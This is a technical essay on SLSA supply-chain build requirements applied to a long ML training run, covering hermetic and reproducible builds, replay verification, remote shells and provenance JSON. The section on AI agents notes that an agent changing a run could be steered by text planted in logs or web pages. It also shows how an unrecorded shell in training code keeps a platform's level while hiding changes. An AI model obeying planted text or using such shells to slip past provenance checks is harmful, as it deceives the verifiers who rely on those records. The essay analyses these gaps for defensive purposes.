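OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if any party can recreate identical files from the same source code. Suozzo (2025), in *"Reproducible build" definition in OpenSSF glossary*, objects that one successful repeat doesn't prove a build is reproducible. A build that varies at random may happen to match once, and the inputs or machines it needs may later become unavailable or expensive.

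### What level 4 required

SLSA v0.1 set out the hermetic rule in some detail:

1. The tenant's build script declares every dependency, including source code and build tools, by a reference that always points to the same file.
2. The control plane fetches those files and checks each one against its digest. If the reference has no digest, the control plane has to use a protected channel.
3. The platform blocks network access while the build steps run.

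The network block was only "best effort". It had to deter a reasonable team from using undeclared inputs, not stop a determined attacker, so an ordinary container without network access was enough. The block's main benefit was a complete list of dependencies. Level 4 provenance had to include everything available to the build, even the initial state of the machine, whereas today's L3 requires only a best effort at completeness.

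The rule doesn't have to ban all downloads. At Fluid Attacks, which builds with Nix, a build can download a file only if the file's expected digest is specified in advance.

The reproducibility rule was much weaker. A build had to give identical output when repeated, or the producer had to explain why it couldn't. The platform could copy the producer's declaration into the provenance without testing it. In the words of an old version of SLSA's FAQ, "there is no actual reproduction, just a claim that reproduction is possible." The FAQ gives two acceptable explanations. One is profile-guided optimization, in which a compiler measures a program as it runs and uses the measurements to make it faster. The other is code signing that changes the file's digest.

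Level 4 therefore required hermetic builds fairly firmly and reproducible builds only loosely. It never required anyone to verify a build by repeating it.

### The reasons SLSA gave

SLSA's release notes for v1.0 attribute the deferral of hermetic builds mainly to timing. The project expected that fixing the concerns people had raised about v0.1 would require incompatible changes later, and it wanted to release a small, stable specification within a reasonable time. It also promised a new major version number for any future incompatible change, so an unsettled rule in v1.0 would have been awkward to correct.

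Nine months before the release, Lock (2022) had already suggested to the specification team, in *1.0 proposal and next steps*, limiting 1.0 to levels 1 to 3. Lock thought this would help 1.0 signal with confidence that the specification was ready for adoption. Lock also wanted level 4 to stay on the website as a draft, so that its disappearance wouldn't surprise people.

Neither document argues that hermetic builds are too expensive or not worth having.

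The current SLSA FAQ gives more substantial reasons, but they concern verified reproducible builds. It lists four limits:

- Repeating a build does not address threats to the source code, the dependencies or distribution.
- Rebuilders that run the same software may all have the same vulnerability.
- Some builds are hard to make reproducible.
- Owners of closed source code would have to share it with outside rebuilders or pay for several independent build systems of their own.

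The FAQ gave the same reasons while level 4 still existed, so those reasons alone can't explain why v1.0 dropped it. SLSA has since deleted the FAQ's paragraph on level 4, but the third reason still ends with "as noted above", which refers to examples that are no longer there.

SLSA may have dropped these requirements because they were too hard, which is a plausible inference but not a documented reason. The release notes don't list the concerns about v0.1, though difficulty may well have been among them.

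### Whether the argument for leaving them out holds up

The argument for not requiring hermetic or reproducible builds has four premises. I inferred the first from the rules, and the other three come from the FAQ.

Requiring hermetic and reproducible builds would add work to every build. Papertrim's volunteers would have to find and declare every download in their build, then remove anything that varies, such as timestamps. Nesbitt's *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains that most package managers historically controlled neither the build environment nor the provenance, so producers got little help.

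Advocates think making a build reproducible usually takes modest effort. In *Add verified reproducible builds, maybe as SLSA 5*, an issue filed with the SLSA project, Wheeler says the typical work is sorting items that arrive in arbitrary order and fixing timestamps. *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, on snarky.ca, suggests that PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, could support reproducible builds without any work by package uploaders. If so, this premise will weaken as the tools improve.

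Some builds can't be repeated exactly, but the FAQ's old examples don't show that this is common. A project that uses profile-guided optimization can save the measurements and declare them as an input, and a verifier can compare files before anyone signs them. Large training runs are a much better example of builds that can't be repeated exactly.

**Closed source code makes independent rebuilding impractical.** This is the most convincing premise for a commercial company. An AI company would have to give a rebuilder its training code and dataset, which may be among its most valuable secrets.

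Rebuilders may share a flaw, so rebuilding shouldn't be the only safeguard. But that risk doesn't justify leaving it out, because a single L3 platform can have the same flaw, with no second result to compare.

Wheeler's main objection is that SLSA assumes build systems that nobody can subvert. "No such systems exist," Wheeler writes, and SolarWinds had just shown that attackers do subvert build systems. Wheeler accepts that hardening a platform reduces the risk, but the objection still seems right because even L3 doesn't cover a malicious administrator.

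The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, has made the requirement work for releases that projects build and sign on an automated build service. It allows this only if the builds are reproducible. Projects must document how to independently rebuild and check a release, then follow those steps for every release. The code is public, so Apache avoids the problem of closed source.

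These premises are mostly arguments against requiring verified reproducibility from everyone. They are weak arguments against an optional higher level, and Wheeler said a new level would be fine. SLSA lets platforms use verified reproducibility as one way to meet its existing requirements. At L2, for example, a platform can generate provenance through a reproducible build that it runs after the original one.

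Trusted execution environments could offer some of the same assurance without repeating the build. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce evidence of what code they are running. In *Attestable builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) use them to link a compiled file to its source code on a system the verifier doesn't trust. The verifier still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and design.

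### What remains of Build L4

SLSA's *Future directions*, part of v1.2, lists four of the old requirements that "may or may not" return in a future Build L4: pinned dependencies, hermetic builds, a complete list of dependencies in the provenance, and reproducible builds. The first three would let a verifier see exactly what went into a build, and the fourth would let another platform check the result.

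According to SLSA's tracking issue for Build L4, the level will probably cover the completeness of provenance, but "nothing has been decided yet", and the work might be merged with hardware-attested builds. Wheeler leads the effort, which suggests that reproducible builds at least have an advocate.

It is unclear whether the next version will keep this list. One SLSA working draft includes it, but a working draft of *Future directions* doesn't mention Build L4.

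SLSA has defined an optional label called SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED, which doesn't belong to any level. A verifier can give it to a file that has provenance from at least two independently operated platforms that the verifier trusts. Papertrim could earn this label without waiting for a Build L4.

### A hermetic training run

The hypothetical 60-day run could be fairly close to hermetic. Its 128 machines need a network to exchange results, but SLSA counts them as one build environment, so a reasonable reading of the old rule would allow traffic among them and block all other traffic. The storage service could supply the code and data, checking each file against its declared digest.

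This would be inconvenient, because engineers couldn't install a missing library from the internet halfway through, and the training program couldn't fetch a helper file from a public website at each restart. Engineers would also need a controlled way to get the loss curve out of the cluster. But finding the undeclared downloads beforehand is little work compared with a 60-day run.

Some training can't meet the rule. If a model learns by browsing the live web, nobody can declare in advance what the websites will return. The team also couldn't have declared the changes on days 20 and 41 at the start, because it didn't know on day 1 that it would make them. Those changes fit the rule only if each segment counts as a separate build with its own declared inputs.

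### Why two training runs give different weights

Even a perfectly hermetic training run may not be reproducible, because computers round numbers when they add them. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

- If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again.
- If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8. Adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

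Real computers work in binary and usually keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the result. Each training step adds up a huge number of small values, and several things can change the order.

A GPU runs thousands of calculations at once. If they all add to a shared total as they finish, the order of the additions can vary from run to run.

The run divides each batch of examples among 1,024 GPUs on 128 machines and then combines their results. If it resumed on 120 machines, each GPU would handle a different share of the batch, and the program would group the additions differently.

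Software that tunes kernels by timing them may pick different versions of a kernel in two runs, and equally correct versions can add numbers in a different order.

Ordinary software has similar problems. Reproducible Builds' *commandments of reproducible builds* include working in a fixed order, keeping parallel tasks from affecting the result, and ignoring the build machine's processor features and speed tests. Training software often breaks these rules on purpose to run faster.

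A tiny difference in the first step slightly changes the weights, which changes every calculation in the second step. After 60 days, the weights from two runs can differ throughout, even if the models perform about equally well. Reproducible Builds compares outputs bit by bit, usually using digests, so a single changed bit fails the check.

A team can remove much of this variation by fixing the random seeds, the order of the data, the GPU model, the software versions, the number of machines and how they divide each batch. It can also use a PyTorch setting that restricts the program to operations that always add in the same order, though these are often slower. If they slowed the invented run by 5%, it would take three more days and about 74,000 more GPU-hours.

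The restarts are an easy way to test whether this worked. If training is deterministic, the model's error at each step repeated after a failure should exactly match the error logged the first time. A mismatch means that some source of variation remains or that a GPU is producing wrong results. The test helps an honest team, but it doesn't prove anything to an outsider, because the job writes the log itself.

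### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Rebuilding papertrim takes another five minutes, but repeating the whole training run would take another 1.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $3 million. A verifier could instead repeat a few randomly chosen hours:

1. The storage service records the digest of each hourly checkpoint when it arrives.
2. The verifier then picks an hour at random. The digests have to come first, so that nobody can prepare matching checkpoints for the chosen hours.
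3. The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of that hour and repeats the training with the recorded code, settings and data.
4. The verifier compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Replaying one hour of training takes 1,024 GPU-hours, or about 0.07% of the run's compute. Replaying 14 of the roughly 1,400 hours would take 1%. If an attacker had tampered with a tenth of the hours, and replaying a tampered hour always revealed the change, the verifier would have about a 77% chance of catching the attack (1 − 0.9¹⁴). If the attacker had altered only one hour, the chance would be 1%.

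Replays are therefore better at exposing a mostly invented training history than at catching a brief attack. For example, a regulator could use them to check that the weights did not simply come from another model, but they would probably miss a poisoned kernel that was active for an hour.

The verifier also needs the checkpoints. Storing all 1,400, at five terabytes each, would take seven petabytes. To reduce this, the verifier could choose at the end of each day which of that day's hours to replay, if any, and the team could then delete the checkpoints no longer needed.

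If the training isn't deterministic, the verifier has to allow small differences, and an attacker can try to hide a change within that allowance. Shorter replays help because rounding differences have less time to grow. The verifier could repeat a single step, but the team would need to save the state immediately before and after it.

Exact replays, by contrast, may repeat a flaw in the original run, because the verifier generally needs the same GPU model and software to get identical numbers. If both clusters use the same compromised GPU library, their weights will match but be wrong. The FAQ's warning about rebuilders that share a vulnerability is therefore more serious for training than for papertrim, which could probably be rebuilt on different kinds of machines.

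Replays don't detect poisoned data either, because repeating the training on the same bad examples gives the same bad weights. The verifier also still needs access to the code and data. A company could let an auditor run replays on its premises, but the auditor would then need some assurance that the company's machines were reporting the actual results.

### What training gains and loses from the omission

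Weights that vary between runs don't disqualify a training run from today's Build L3. They wouldn't have disqualified it under the former level 4's reproducibility rule either, because a team could have explained that GPU arithmetic made exact repetition impractical. Removing the rule mostly saves the team from writing that explanation.

Dropping the hermetic rule makes more difference. It allows runs to use live websites, install software along the way or read data that nobody listed in advance, and a verifier can't count on the provenance to list the whole dataset. Dropping the rule gives up a lot of assurance to avoid fairly little work, since a well-prepared training run could declare its dataset without much trouble.

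A company can still apply the old hermetic rule to its own release runs and put the digest of the dataset manifest in the external parameters. This wouldn't raise its SLSA level, so a customer who wants it would have to ask for it specifically. The customer could also ask for replays, but those wouldn't qualify for the SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED label, because the second platform would repeat only a few hours of training and wouldn't produce the final weights.

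## Build length, single invocation and human steps: what the build model assumes

SLSA's old hermetic rule did not allow unplanned changes. The wording of v1.2 supports only one of four similar assumptions that the current rules might seem to make: that builds are short, scripted, started once, and untouched by people while they run. Some of the others still apply in build services and in verification.

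### Short

SLSA v1.2 does not limit how long a build may take. It defines a build as a process that turns inputs into outputs "within a single build environment on a platform". The 128 machines in the invented run count as one environment. SLSA v0.1 also counted the machines in a build as one environment, even when the build was split between GitHub Actions and a remote service.

The requirement for an ephemeral environment isn't a time limit either. An environment that serves only one build can last 60 days.

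The closest thing to a time limit is a question in the guide to assessing platforms: "How long could a compromised build environment remain active in the build platform?" No answer automatically fails a platform. The answer is a few minutes for papertrim and up to 60 days for the training run, because most of its machines stay in place through the restarts. A verifier could reasonably find 60 days too long and credit the platform with a lower level.

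Commercial build services do set limits. GitHub stops a job after six hours on its own machines and after five days on a self-hosted runner. A workflow run can last at most 35 days, including time spent waiting for approval. The 60-day training run would need 240 six-hour jobs or 12 five-day jobs, spread over at least two workflow runs. GitHub also limits a customer to 100 GPU jobs at once on its own machines, fewer than the training run's 128 machines, though its support staff can raise the limit.

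These limits don't affect a platform's SLSA level, but they provide some security. An intruder in a job on GitHub's own machines has at most six hours before the job ends. A company's training cluster has no such limit unless the company sets one.

### Scripted

SLSA once required builds to be scripted. From the lowest level of v0.1, a build script had to define every step, and "The only manual command, if any, was to invoke the build script." Two related rules applied at higher levels:

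- **Build as code** required the build's definition to come from text files under version control.
- **Parameterless** meant that users could choose the source code and the entry point, but no other setting of theirs could affect the output. SLSA's *Requirements*, a working draft of v1.0, places this rule in the old level 4.

A disciplined training team could have met the last two requirements by keeping every setting in its repository. The scripted-build rule would have been harder to meet, because the engineer who stops the job on day 20 gives a manual command in the middle of the build.

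Version 1.0 dropped all three. In the release notes, SLSA calls the first two "redundant" without explaining why. The likely reason is that, according to the same notes, platforms may now offer users any parameters "as long as it is possible to compare these parameters to expectations". A setting that someone types in by hand is then acceptable if the provenance lists it and a verifier checks it.

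The rules may not come back. The working draft listed parameterless builds as a candidate for a future Build L4, but v1.2's list omits them. However, according to a note in v1.2, the producer rules that v1.0 removed will still be reassessed.

SLSA v1.2 no longer has any wording that supports the assumption that a build is scripted. The build model allows "arbitrary steps", and the word "automatically" in the L1 requirements applies to generating provenance. The advice to verifiers still partly reflects the old rule. SLSA warns that a list of commands is hard to verify because the commands change with every build, and suggests keeping them in a repository and recording the repository instead. Training teams would do well to follow this advice, although it isn't required.

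### Started once

The text of the SLSA build model supports the assumption that a build is invoked and started once. A tenant "invokes the build by specifying external parameters", and the control plane sets up an environment and "then starts the execution within that environment". External parameters are by definition what the control plane uses "to initialize the build", which leaves no obvious place for a value that arrives on day 20 of a training run.

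However, this describes a typical build and is not a requirement. No rule prohibits a platform from starting the same build again after a machine breaks, and ordinary build services already do so. GitHub lets users re-run a workflow run up to 50 times, in whole or in part, so the hypothetical run's 20 restarts would fall within that limit.

Real training runs can restart far more often. The best-known case is the Llama 3 run, which had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports newer figures. Over three months, the company's platform logged about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 language-model training jobs. In 9,582 of those incidents (17.3%), people stopped a job to change its code or data.

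One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days. At that rate, the invented run, which has about as many GPUs, would have 168 segments instead of 21. The engineers on the real job were still tuning its speed, so a run that needed less tuning would probably restart less often.

ByteDance's figures for two production runs on 9,600 GPUs separate the causes more clearly:

| | Three-month run | One-month run |
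|---|---|---|
| Incidents in total | 175 | 125 |
| System removed suspect machines and restarted | 143 | 80 |
| People changed code or data | 20 | 31 |
| System reverted the code to an earlier version | 12 | 14 |

The one-month run used a less common model design that needed more custom code, and people changed it about once a day.

Many of these changes are deliberate improvements. Wan and colleagues describe LLM training as "akin to a scientific experiment." ByteDance trains a model in stages, with different mixtures of data and progressively longer texts, and sometimes adds machines between stages. Its engineers also keep rewriting the training code to use the GPUs more efficiently. In the two production runs, efficiency rose to 1.25 and 1.58 times its starting value. A rule against changing the code after day 1 would have prevented those gains.

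Stopping a training run is expensive, though. *TrainMover* (2024) estimates that interruptions waste $86,000 a day on a 16,000-GPU job. Engineers therefore have good reason to change a run without stopping it, and such changes are the easiest for the control plane to miss.

### Untouched by people

SLSA v1.2 does not require a build to run unattended. Under the isolation guarantees, the platform "MUST NOT open services that allow for remote influence" unless the provenance lists every such interaction, so people may intervene through the platform if it records what they do.

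A draft of v1.0 worded the clause differently: "The build SHOULD NOT open services that allow for remote influence." This was advice to the tenant, with no exception for recorded interactions. The current clause is stricter because it uses "MUST", but it applies only to the platform and no longer covers services that the tenant's own code opens.

The clause also fits awkwardly with the definition of external parameters, because a command that somebody types on day 23 doesn't initialize anything. The most sensible reading is that the clause extends the definition, so that anything a person does through the platform's services counts as an input, even after the build has started. Otherwise the exception would have no use, since nobody can log in to a build that hasn't started.

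### Changing the learning rate on day 23

Suppose the model's error starts climbing again on day 23, three days after an engineer lowered the learning rate, and the engineer decides to halve the rate. P is the configuration used since day 20, and P′ is the same configuration with the halved rate. Continuing with P would produce weights with digest X, while switching to P′ produces weights with digest Y.

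Whether the run still meets L3 depends on how the new rate reaches the training program. A shell is a command line on one of the run's machines.

| How the change arrives | What the provenance lists for Y | Does it meet Build L3? |
|---|---|---|
| Through the platform's shell, with no record of the session | P | No |
| Through the platform's shell, with a full record | P and everything the engineer did | Yes |
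| Through a shell that the training program opened | P | Yes, going by the wording |
| Through a reviewed commit and a restart | P until day 23, then P′ | Yes |

Clusters commonly let the owner of a job open a shell on its machines. The engineer can log in, edit a settings file that the training program rereads every few minutes, and log out, all within two minutes and without stopping any GPU. If the platform doesn't record the session, the provenance will falsely attribute Y to P. The platform fails L3 even if nobody uses the shell, because the level depends on what the platform allows.

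Because the clause covers every interaction, the record has to include the engineer's commands and the contents of any files they brought in, as well as who logged in and when. The platform also has to keep the record off the 128 machines, where the training program has root and could edit it. One way to do this is to route all sessions through a gateway that the control plane operates.

Some build services already route sessions this way. In debug mode, users of Harness' commercial build service reach a running build through one of the company's own servers, according to Harness' *debug mode*. They end the session by aborting the build, then run a new one to see whether they have solved the problem. Papertrim's volunteers could easily adopt a rule never to release a build that somebody has logged in to. If somebody logged in on day 23 of a training run, the same rule would mean discarding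 more than three weeks of work, or at least everything since the last checkpoint before the login.

In the **reviewed commit** case, the engineer changes the rate in the repository, a colleague approves the change, and the job restarts from a checkpoint with a request that names the new commit. The control plane receives P′ directly and can record it without relying on the job.

To meet L3, the new value only has to pass through something that the tenant can't edit and that feeds the provenance. An unreviewed commit would also have met L3, because review belongs to the Source track. The engineer could even change the rate without restarting the run if the training program accepted new settings only from a control-plane service that recorded each one.

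The restart also uses little of the run's compute. In ByteDance's tests on 128 machines, putting a job back in the queue and setting it up again took 454 seconds, while updating the code in place took 46. Those machines had 16 GPUs each, twice as many as in the invented run, so the times are only a rough guide. At 454 seconds, the restart would take up about 129 of the invented run's 1.5 million GPU-hours. ByteDance also holds back less urgent code changes until the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. The invented run fails only every three days or so, which is too long to wait when the error is climbing.

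### A shell that the training program opens itself

The training program could also start a small program that connects to an outside server and waits for commands. The platform would keep its level, even though the provenance doesn't mention the halved rate, because the platform has opened no service and the build itself requested the influence.

SignPath, a company that signs software and issues SLSA provenance, interprets the clause similarly. It accepts GitHub's hosted machines for L3 because they don't allow remote connections "unless explicitly specified in the build definition". SignPath's provenance identifies the exact version of that definition, so a reader could learn that the build opened a shell, but not what anyone typed into it.

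It is hard to say whether the resulting provenance is false. SLSA's definition of an attack assumes that a build with parameters P would produce one particular file, X. Once the program opens a shell, P can produce X, Y or something else, depending on who connects. The statement that P produced Y is true in a narrow sense, but it doesn't explain how the weights were produced. A verifier who read the training code would find the shell and should probably reject the weights, while one who compared only the repository address would accept them.

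The two shells can do equal damage, but they differ in who is responsible for them. This distinction makes sense for a public build service, which can't inspect every customer's code. It makes much less sense for a company that runs its own cluster and also writes the training code, because the company could keep its L3 rating by moving an unrecorded shell from the platform into the program. A company that wants informative provenance should follow the older draft and keep such services out of its builds. Blocking outbound connections from the training machines would enforce this fairly well.

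### Changes made by AI agents

Software already changes training runs without waiting for a person. In ByteDance's two production runs, it reverted 26 code versions. An AI agent could similarly watch the error overnight and halve the learning rate when the error rises.

The build levels don't distinguish between people and software. If the agent uses the platform's shell, it is a remote influence, and the platform has to record its actions as it would an engineer's.

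The agent could instead run inside the build environment from the start, with its model and instructions among the recorded inputs. Its decisions would then be build steps, like reductions in the learning rate that follow a fixed schedule, and L3 wouldn't require a record of each one. A record would still be useful, because the agent may decide differently if somebody repeats the run.

If the agent relies on a model that another company hosts, L3 permits the model's influence on the build because the build requested it. But the company could replace the model partway through the 60 days, and the provenance might not record the change, since its list of dependencies may be incomplete.

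The Source track does distinguish between people and software. A "trusted person" is a human who may propose and approve changes. A "trusted robot" is software that an organization authorizes to act "in explicitly defined contexts". No single person may be able to influence the robot's identity or code. An agent could therefore write the commit on day 23, but it couldn't count as one of the two trusted persons who review changes at Source L4.

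It's doubtful that an AI agent qualifies as a trusted robot. The definition requires the robot's code to be protected, but someone might steer an agent without changing its code, by planting text in a log file or web page that it reads.

Human review of every change would also be difficult. The draft of v1.0 called for two people to review even changes that robots write, but left open whether this was practical. An agent that proposed one change an hour would generate 1,440 over the run, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. Two people could more realistically approve limits in advance, such as letting the agent lower the learning rate but not raise it or touch the dataset. The control plane could then reject any request outside those limits.

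### Expectations still presume a consistent process

A run can meet L3 and still fail verification, because verification depends on the producer building "in a consistent manner". The draft of v1.0 referred to build parameters "that stay constant between builds". That phrase is gone from v1.2, but trust on first use still relies on parameters staying constant. SLSA's provenance format treats external parameters as untrusted and requires somebody downstream to verify them.

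The assumption that people do not intervene in builds has more effect during verification than in the build requirements. If the platform accurately records an engineer's shell session, the standard check for unfamiliar parameters will reject the build, even though the team has been honest.

SLSA lets a verifier allow for some of these changes by accepting a range of values for a parameter, if every value in the range is safe. For the learning rate, the range could run from zero to the value on day 1, since a lower rate might spoil the model but can't make it learn anything that isn't in the data. The dataset has no equally safe range, because even removing files, as the team does on day 41, could change how the model behaves.

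The verifier could also set expectations for where changes come from instead of what they contain, by requiring every new configuration to come from one protected branch of the team's repository, with two approvals. This rule would accept the commit on day 23 and reject the shell session. It is probably the best choice for training, although an outsider would still have to trust the two reviewers' judgment.

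The team could also update its expectations on day 23 to match the new rate. SLSA allows this and suggests requiring two people to agree. But an expectation written to fit a change can't reveal that the change was wrong.

### Cutting a long run into short builds

L3 allows a team to divide a long training run into a series of builds, each starting from the previous build's checkpoint and producing the next one. Each build would be fairly short and start once, and people would change settings only between builds, where the new values are ordinary external parameters. One could therefore argue that training needs no special treatment.

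The main drawback is setup time. L3 requires a fresh environment for each build, so the team can't use ByteDance's 46-second update, which is fast because it keeps the existing environment. The table gives the estimated delay for the invented run, including the extra restart on day 23. The estimate uses ByteDance's requeuing time of 454 seconds and the earlier assumption that reinstalling all 128 machines takes an hour.

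| Where the team cuts the run | Builds | Total requeuing time | Total reinstallation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever people change something | 4 | 23 minutes | 3 hours |
| At every restart | 22 | 2.6 hours | 21 hours |
| Every six hours, to fit GitHub's limit for hosted jobs | 240 | 30 hours | 10 days |

Splitting the training run into separate builds also reduces how much of it the final provenance covers. With 240 builds, the last one's provenance covers only six hours, or 0.4% of the training, and checking the other 239 is optional because SLSA levels aren't transitive.

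Shorter builds do limit how long an intruder can stay on the machines, but any tampering with the weights carries over in the checkpoint.

The best compromise is probably to start a new build only when people change something. The invented run would then consist of four builds, and the 18 restarts after failures would happen within them. This depends on reading the single start in SLSA's build model as a description rather than a requirement. If an auditor insisted that every start is a new build, the team would need 22 builds and spend about a day of the 60 on setup.

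## Describing a training run in the SLSA provenance format

The control plane has to record a training run in a form that a verifier's software can read, however the team divides the run into builds. SLSA recommends a format, though a producer and a consumer may agree on another. SLSA's format has fields for most facts about a training run, but they describe how a build started, so changes made after the start are hard to record.

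### Envelope, statement and predicate

An attestation in this format has three layers:

- The **envelope** holds the message and its signature. SLSA recommends a simple format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
- The **statement** lists the artifacts that the attestation is about, each with its digest, and identifies the kind of information that follows. Its format comes from in-toto, an open-source framework for attestations about software.
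- The **predicate** is the information itself. SLSA's build provenance is one kind of predicate, and a vulnerability scan could be another.

This separation lets a registry check a signature and find every attestation about papertrim 2.4.0 without understanding any of the predicates.

The statement's subject field lists its artifacts. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, each entry represents one artifact, and verifiers match entries purely by digest. The file name is optional. An entry can give digests from several algorithms, and one match is enough, so an entry is only as strong as the weakest algorithm the verifier accepts. The documentation of in-toto's Go library on pkg.go.dev still lists MD5, but verifiers should ignore this old algorithm because attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 digest.

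### The fields of the predicate

SLSA's predicate has two halves. The build definition covers the inputs, and the run details cover one particular execution.

| Field | What it holds | Who fills it in | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| buildType | An identifier for the template that explains how to read the inputs | Control plane | Yes |
| externalParameters | The values that the tenant passed to the platform | The tenant chooses the values and the control plane records them | Yes, and complete at L3 |
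| internalParameters | Values that the platform set itself, such as the type of machine | Control plane | No |
| resolvedDependencies | Artifacts that the build fetched | Control plane or tenant | No |
| builder | The platform's identifier and, optionally, its software versions | Control plane | Only the identifier |
| metadata | An identifier for this execution, with start and finish times | Control plane | No |
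| byproducts | Logs and other files that may help with debugging | Control plane or tenant | No |

The same fields are required at every level from L1 up, although L3 is stricter about which ones a tenant may fill in.

A company would probably have to define its own build type for training. The build type's identifier should lead to a document that describes the process, lists the permitted parameters, explains how to start a build and gives a complete example.

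The builder's identifier alone is meant to determine the SLSA level. If a platform has modes with different security, SLSA requires a separate identifier for each mode. A training cluster could have one identifier for release runs and another for experiments, so the provenance would show which segments ran under the looser rules.

Byproducts should not include every intermediate file, so the run's 1,400 hourly checkpoints don't belong there. The log that contains the loss curve does.

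### One segment in JSON

The format uses JSON, a plain-text way to write named values. The example below describes the segment of the invented run that starts on day 20, after the engineer lowers the learning rate, and ends with a hardware failure on day 22. It assumes the team keeps the learning rate in a file in its repository. The digests and the example.com addresses are made up.

```json
{
  "_type": "https://in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
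  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "checkpoint-0515.manifest",
      "digest": {
        "sha256": "5d41a8c07e93b26f1c84d7f0a2593eb690f2c6b81d47e35a7be03d915fa8c264"
      }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "https://slsa.dev/provenance/v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "https://example.com/training-segment/v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "https://example.com/lab/training",
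        "ref": "refs/heads/release-run",
        "dataset": "sha256:a7c3185e6bf2049d3e90d41fb86a7c25f15b8e07c9426da308d6e2b93a7f541c",
        "startFrom": "sha256:2f8b60d9c51ea734e46d1a9753bc08f27c05b3f8419ed26ad18f3e62a0b7495c"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {
          "uri": "git+https://example.com/lab/training@refs/heads/release-run",
          "digest": {
            "gitCommit": "9b4e7d2c61f0a835c7d20e94b1f6385a4ec81d73"
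          }
        },
        {
          "name": "dataset.manifest",
          "digest": {
            "sha256": "a7c3185e6bf2049d3e90d41fb86a7c25f15b8e07c9426da308d6e2b93a7f541c"
          }
        },
        {
          "name": "checkpoint-0462.manifest",
          "digest": {
            "sha256": "2f8b60d9c51ea734e46d1a9753bc08f27c05b3f8419ed26ad18f3e62a0b7495c"
          }
        }
      ]
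    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {
        "id": "https://example.com/cluster/release-runs"
      },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "release-run-segment-08",
        "startedOn": "2026-09-20T14:10:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-09-22T19:32:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The subject is a manifest of the checkpoint's files, because a checkpoint this large has many files. A real statement would list all 53 or so checkpoints from the segment, because nobody knows when the segment ends which one the team will resume from. It is usually the latest, but on day 20 the engineer went back to one saved before the error jumped.

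The learning rate doesn't appear anywhere. A reader who wants it has to look up the commit and open the settings file.

The dataset and the starting checkpoint each appear both as external parameters, because the job request named them by digest, and as dependencies, so that software can follow the link to their own provenance. SLSA advises that parameters contain only the values the tenant passed in, and that digests the platform looks up go in the list of dependencies. If the request had given only a storage address for the dataset, the digest would have belonged only in the dependency list, which is optional.

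### One statement for the whole run

The control plane could instead write a single statement on day 60, with the final weights as its subject. The external parameters would be the configuration from day 1 and a list of changes: a lower learning rate from day 20 and a new dataset from day 41. A reader would have the whole history in one signed document.

This design handles verification badly. A verifier should reject any external parameter it doesn't recognize, so an ordinary tool would find a field called "changes" and reject the weights. The company can avoid this by defining the field in its build type. But the verifier then needs an expected value for it, and nobody could have written one on day 1. If the team writes the expected value after the run, it will match whatever happened.

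The list of changes has the same fault as the lists of commands that SLSA warns against recording: it is different every time.

The company can't solve the problem by moving the list out of the external parameters. SLSA lets platforms add their own fields elsewhere in the predicate, but verifiers must ignore any they don't recognize, and an added field must not change the meaning of any other. The list would change the meaning of the learning rate from day 1, which is only correct until day 20.

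The dependencies would also be confusing, because the format defines them as an unordered collection. For the whole run, that collection would contain two dataset manifests, several commits and 20 checkpoints, with nothing to show which commit went with which dataset. The platform could add notes to each entry, but again a verifier may ignore them.

The team also can't issue a single statement for the whole run until the run ends. If somebody stole the weights on day 50 or the team released an early checkpoint, those weights would not have provenance yet.

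### A chain of 21 statements

Alternatively, at the end of every segment, the team can write a statement like the JSON example. Each statement names the checkpoint its segment started from, and that checkpoint is a subject of an earlier statement. A verifier can start from the final weights and follow the digests back to day 1. It doesn't need the checkpoints themselves, most of which the team will probably have deleted.

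All 21 statements use the same four external parameters, so a verifier that knows the build type will recognize every field. The repository and branch never change, and the dataset has two permitted values, one before day 41 and one after. The starting checkpoint differs every time, so the verifier can't check it by comparing the JSON text, which is enough to verify parameters according to SLSA. The verifier instead needs a rule that the starting checkpoint must be a subject of another statement it has accepted. This is a small addition to an ordinary tool, and it seems consistent with SLSA, which allows a verifier to accept a range of values when all of them are safe.

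The first segment starts from random weights, so it has no checkpoint to name. The build type should require an explicit value in the checkpoint field, such as "random", because the format treats an empty field the same as a missing one. If the field were empty, a verifier couldn't tell whether the segment started from random weights or nobody recorded the starting weights.

As with any run cut into short builds, the last statement covers only a small part of the training, here about a twentieth, and SLSA doesn't require a verifier to check the earlier ones. The company also has to keep and distribute all 21 statements, since a verifier can't trace the training back past a missing one.

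A verification summary attestation is a signed record that a verifier has checked an artifact. A company's security team or an outside auditor could follow the chain once, then issue a summary for the final weights. Users would then have to check only the summary, but they would have to trust whoever issued it.

Following the digests also shows more accurately what shaped the weights. Suppose that on day 20 the engineer chose a checkpoint from two segments back. The segment in between contributed nothing to the final model, so it isn't on the path from the final weights to day 1. A single statement would include it with everything else. But somebody who wants to know how much computing power the company used would also need to count the abandoned segment, and nothing in the chain shows that it exists.

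The chain is the better choice because it needs no new fields and each statement describes a build with fixed inputs, as the format expects. It would also work with three statements if a new build starts only when people change something. The checkpoints from restarts after failures could then go in the unordered list without confusion, because the configuration was the same throughout each build. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype that collects linked records of this kind from training through deployment.

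### Turning human changes into commits

The JSON example is short because the team keeps its settings in the repository. SLSA recommends this because a verifier that checks the source code then also checks the compiler flags stored with it. The same applies to the learning rate, batch size and data mixing proportions.

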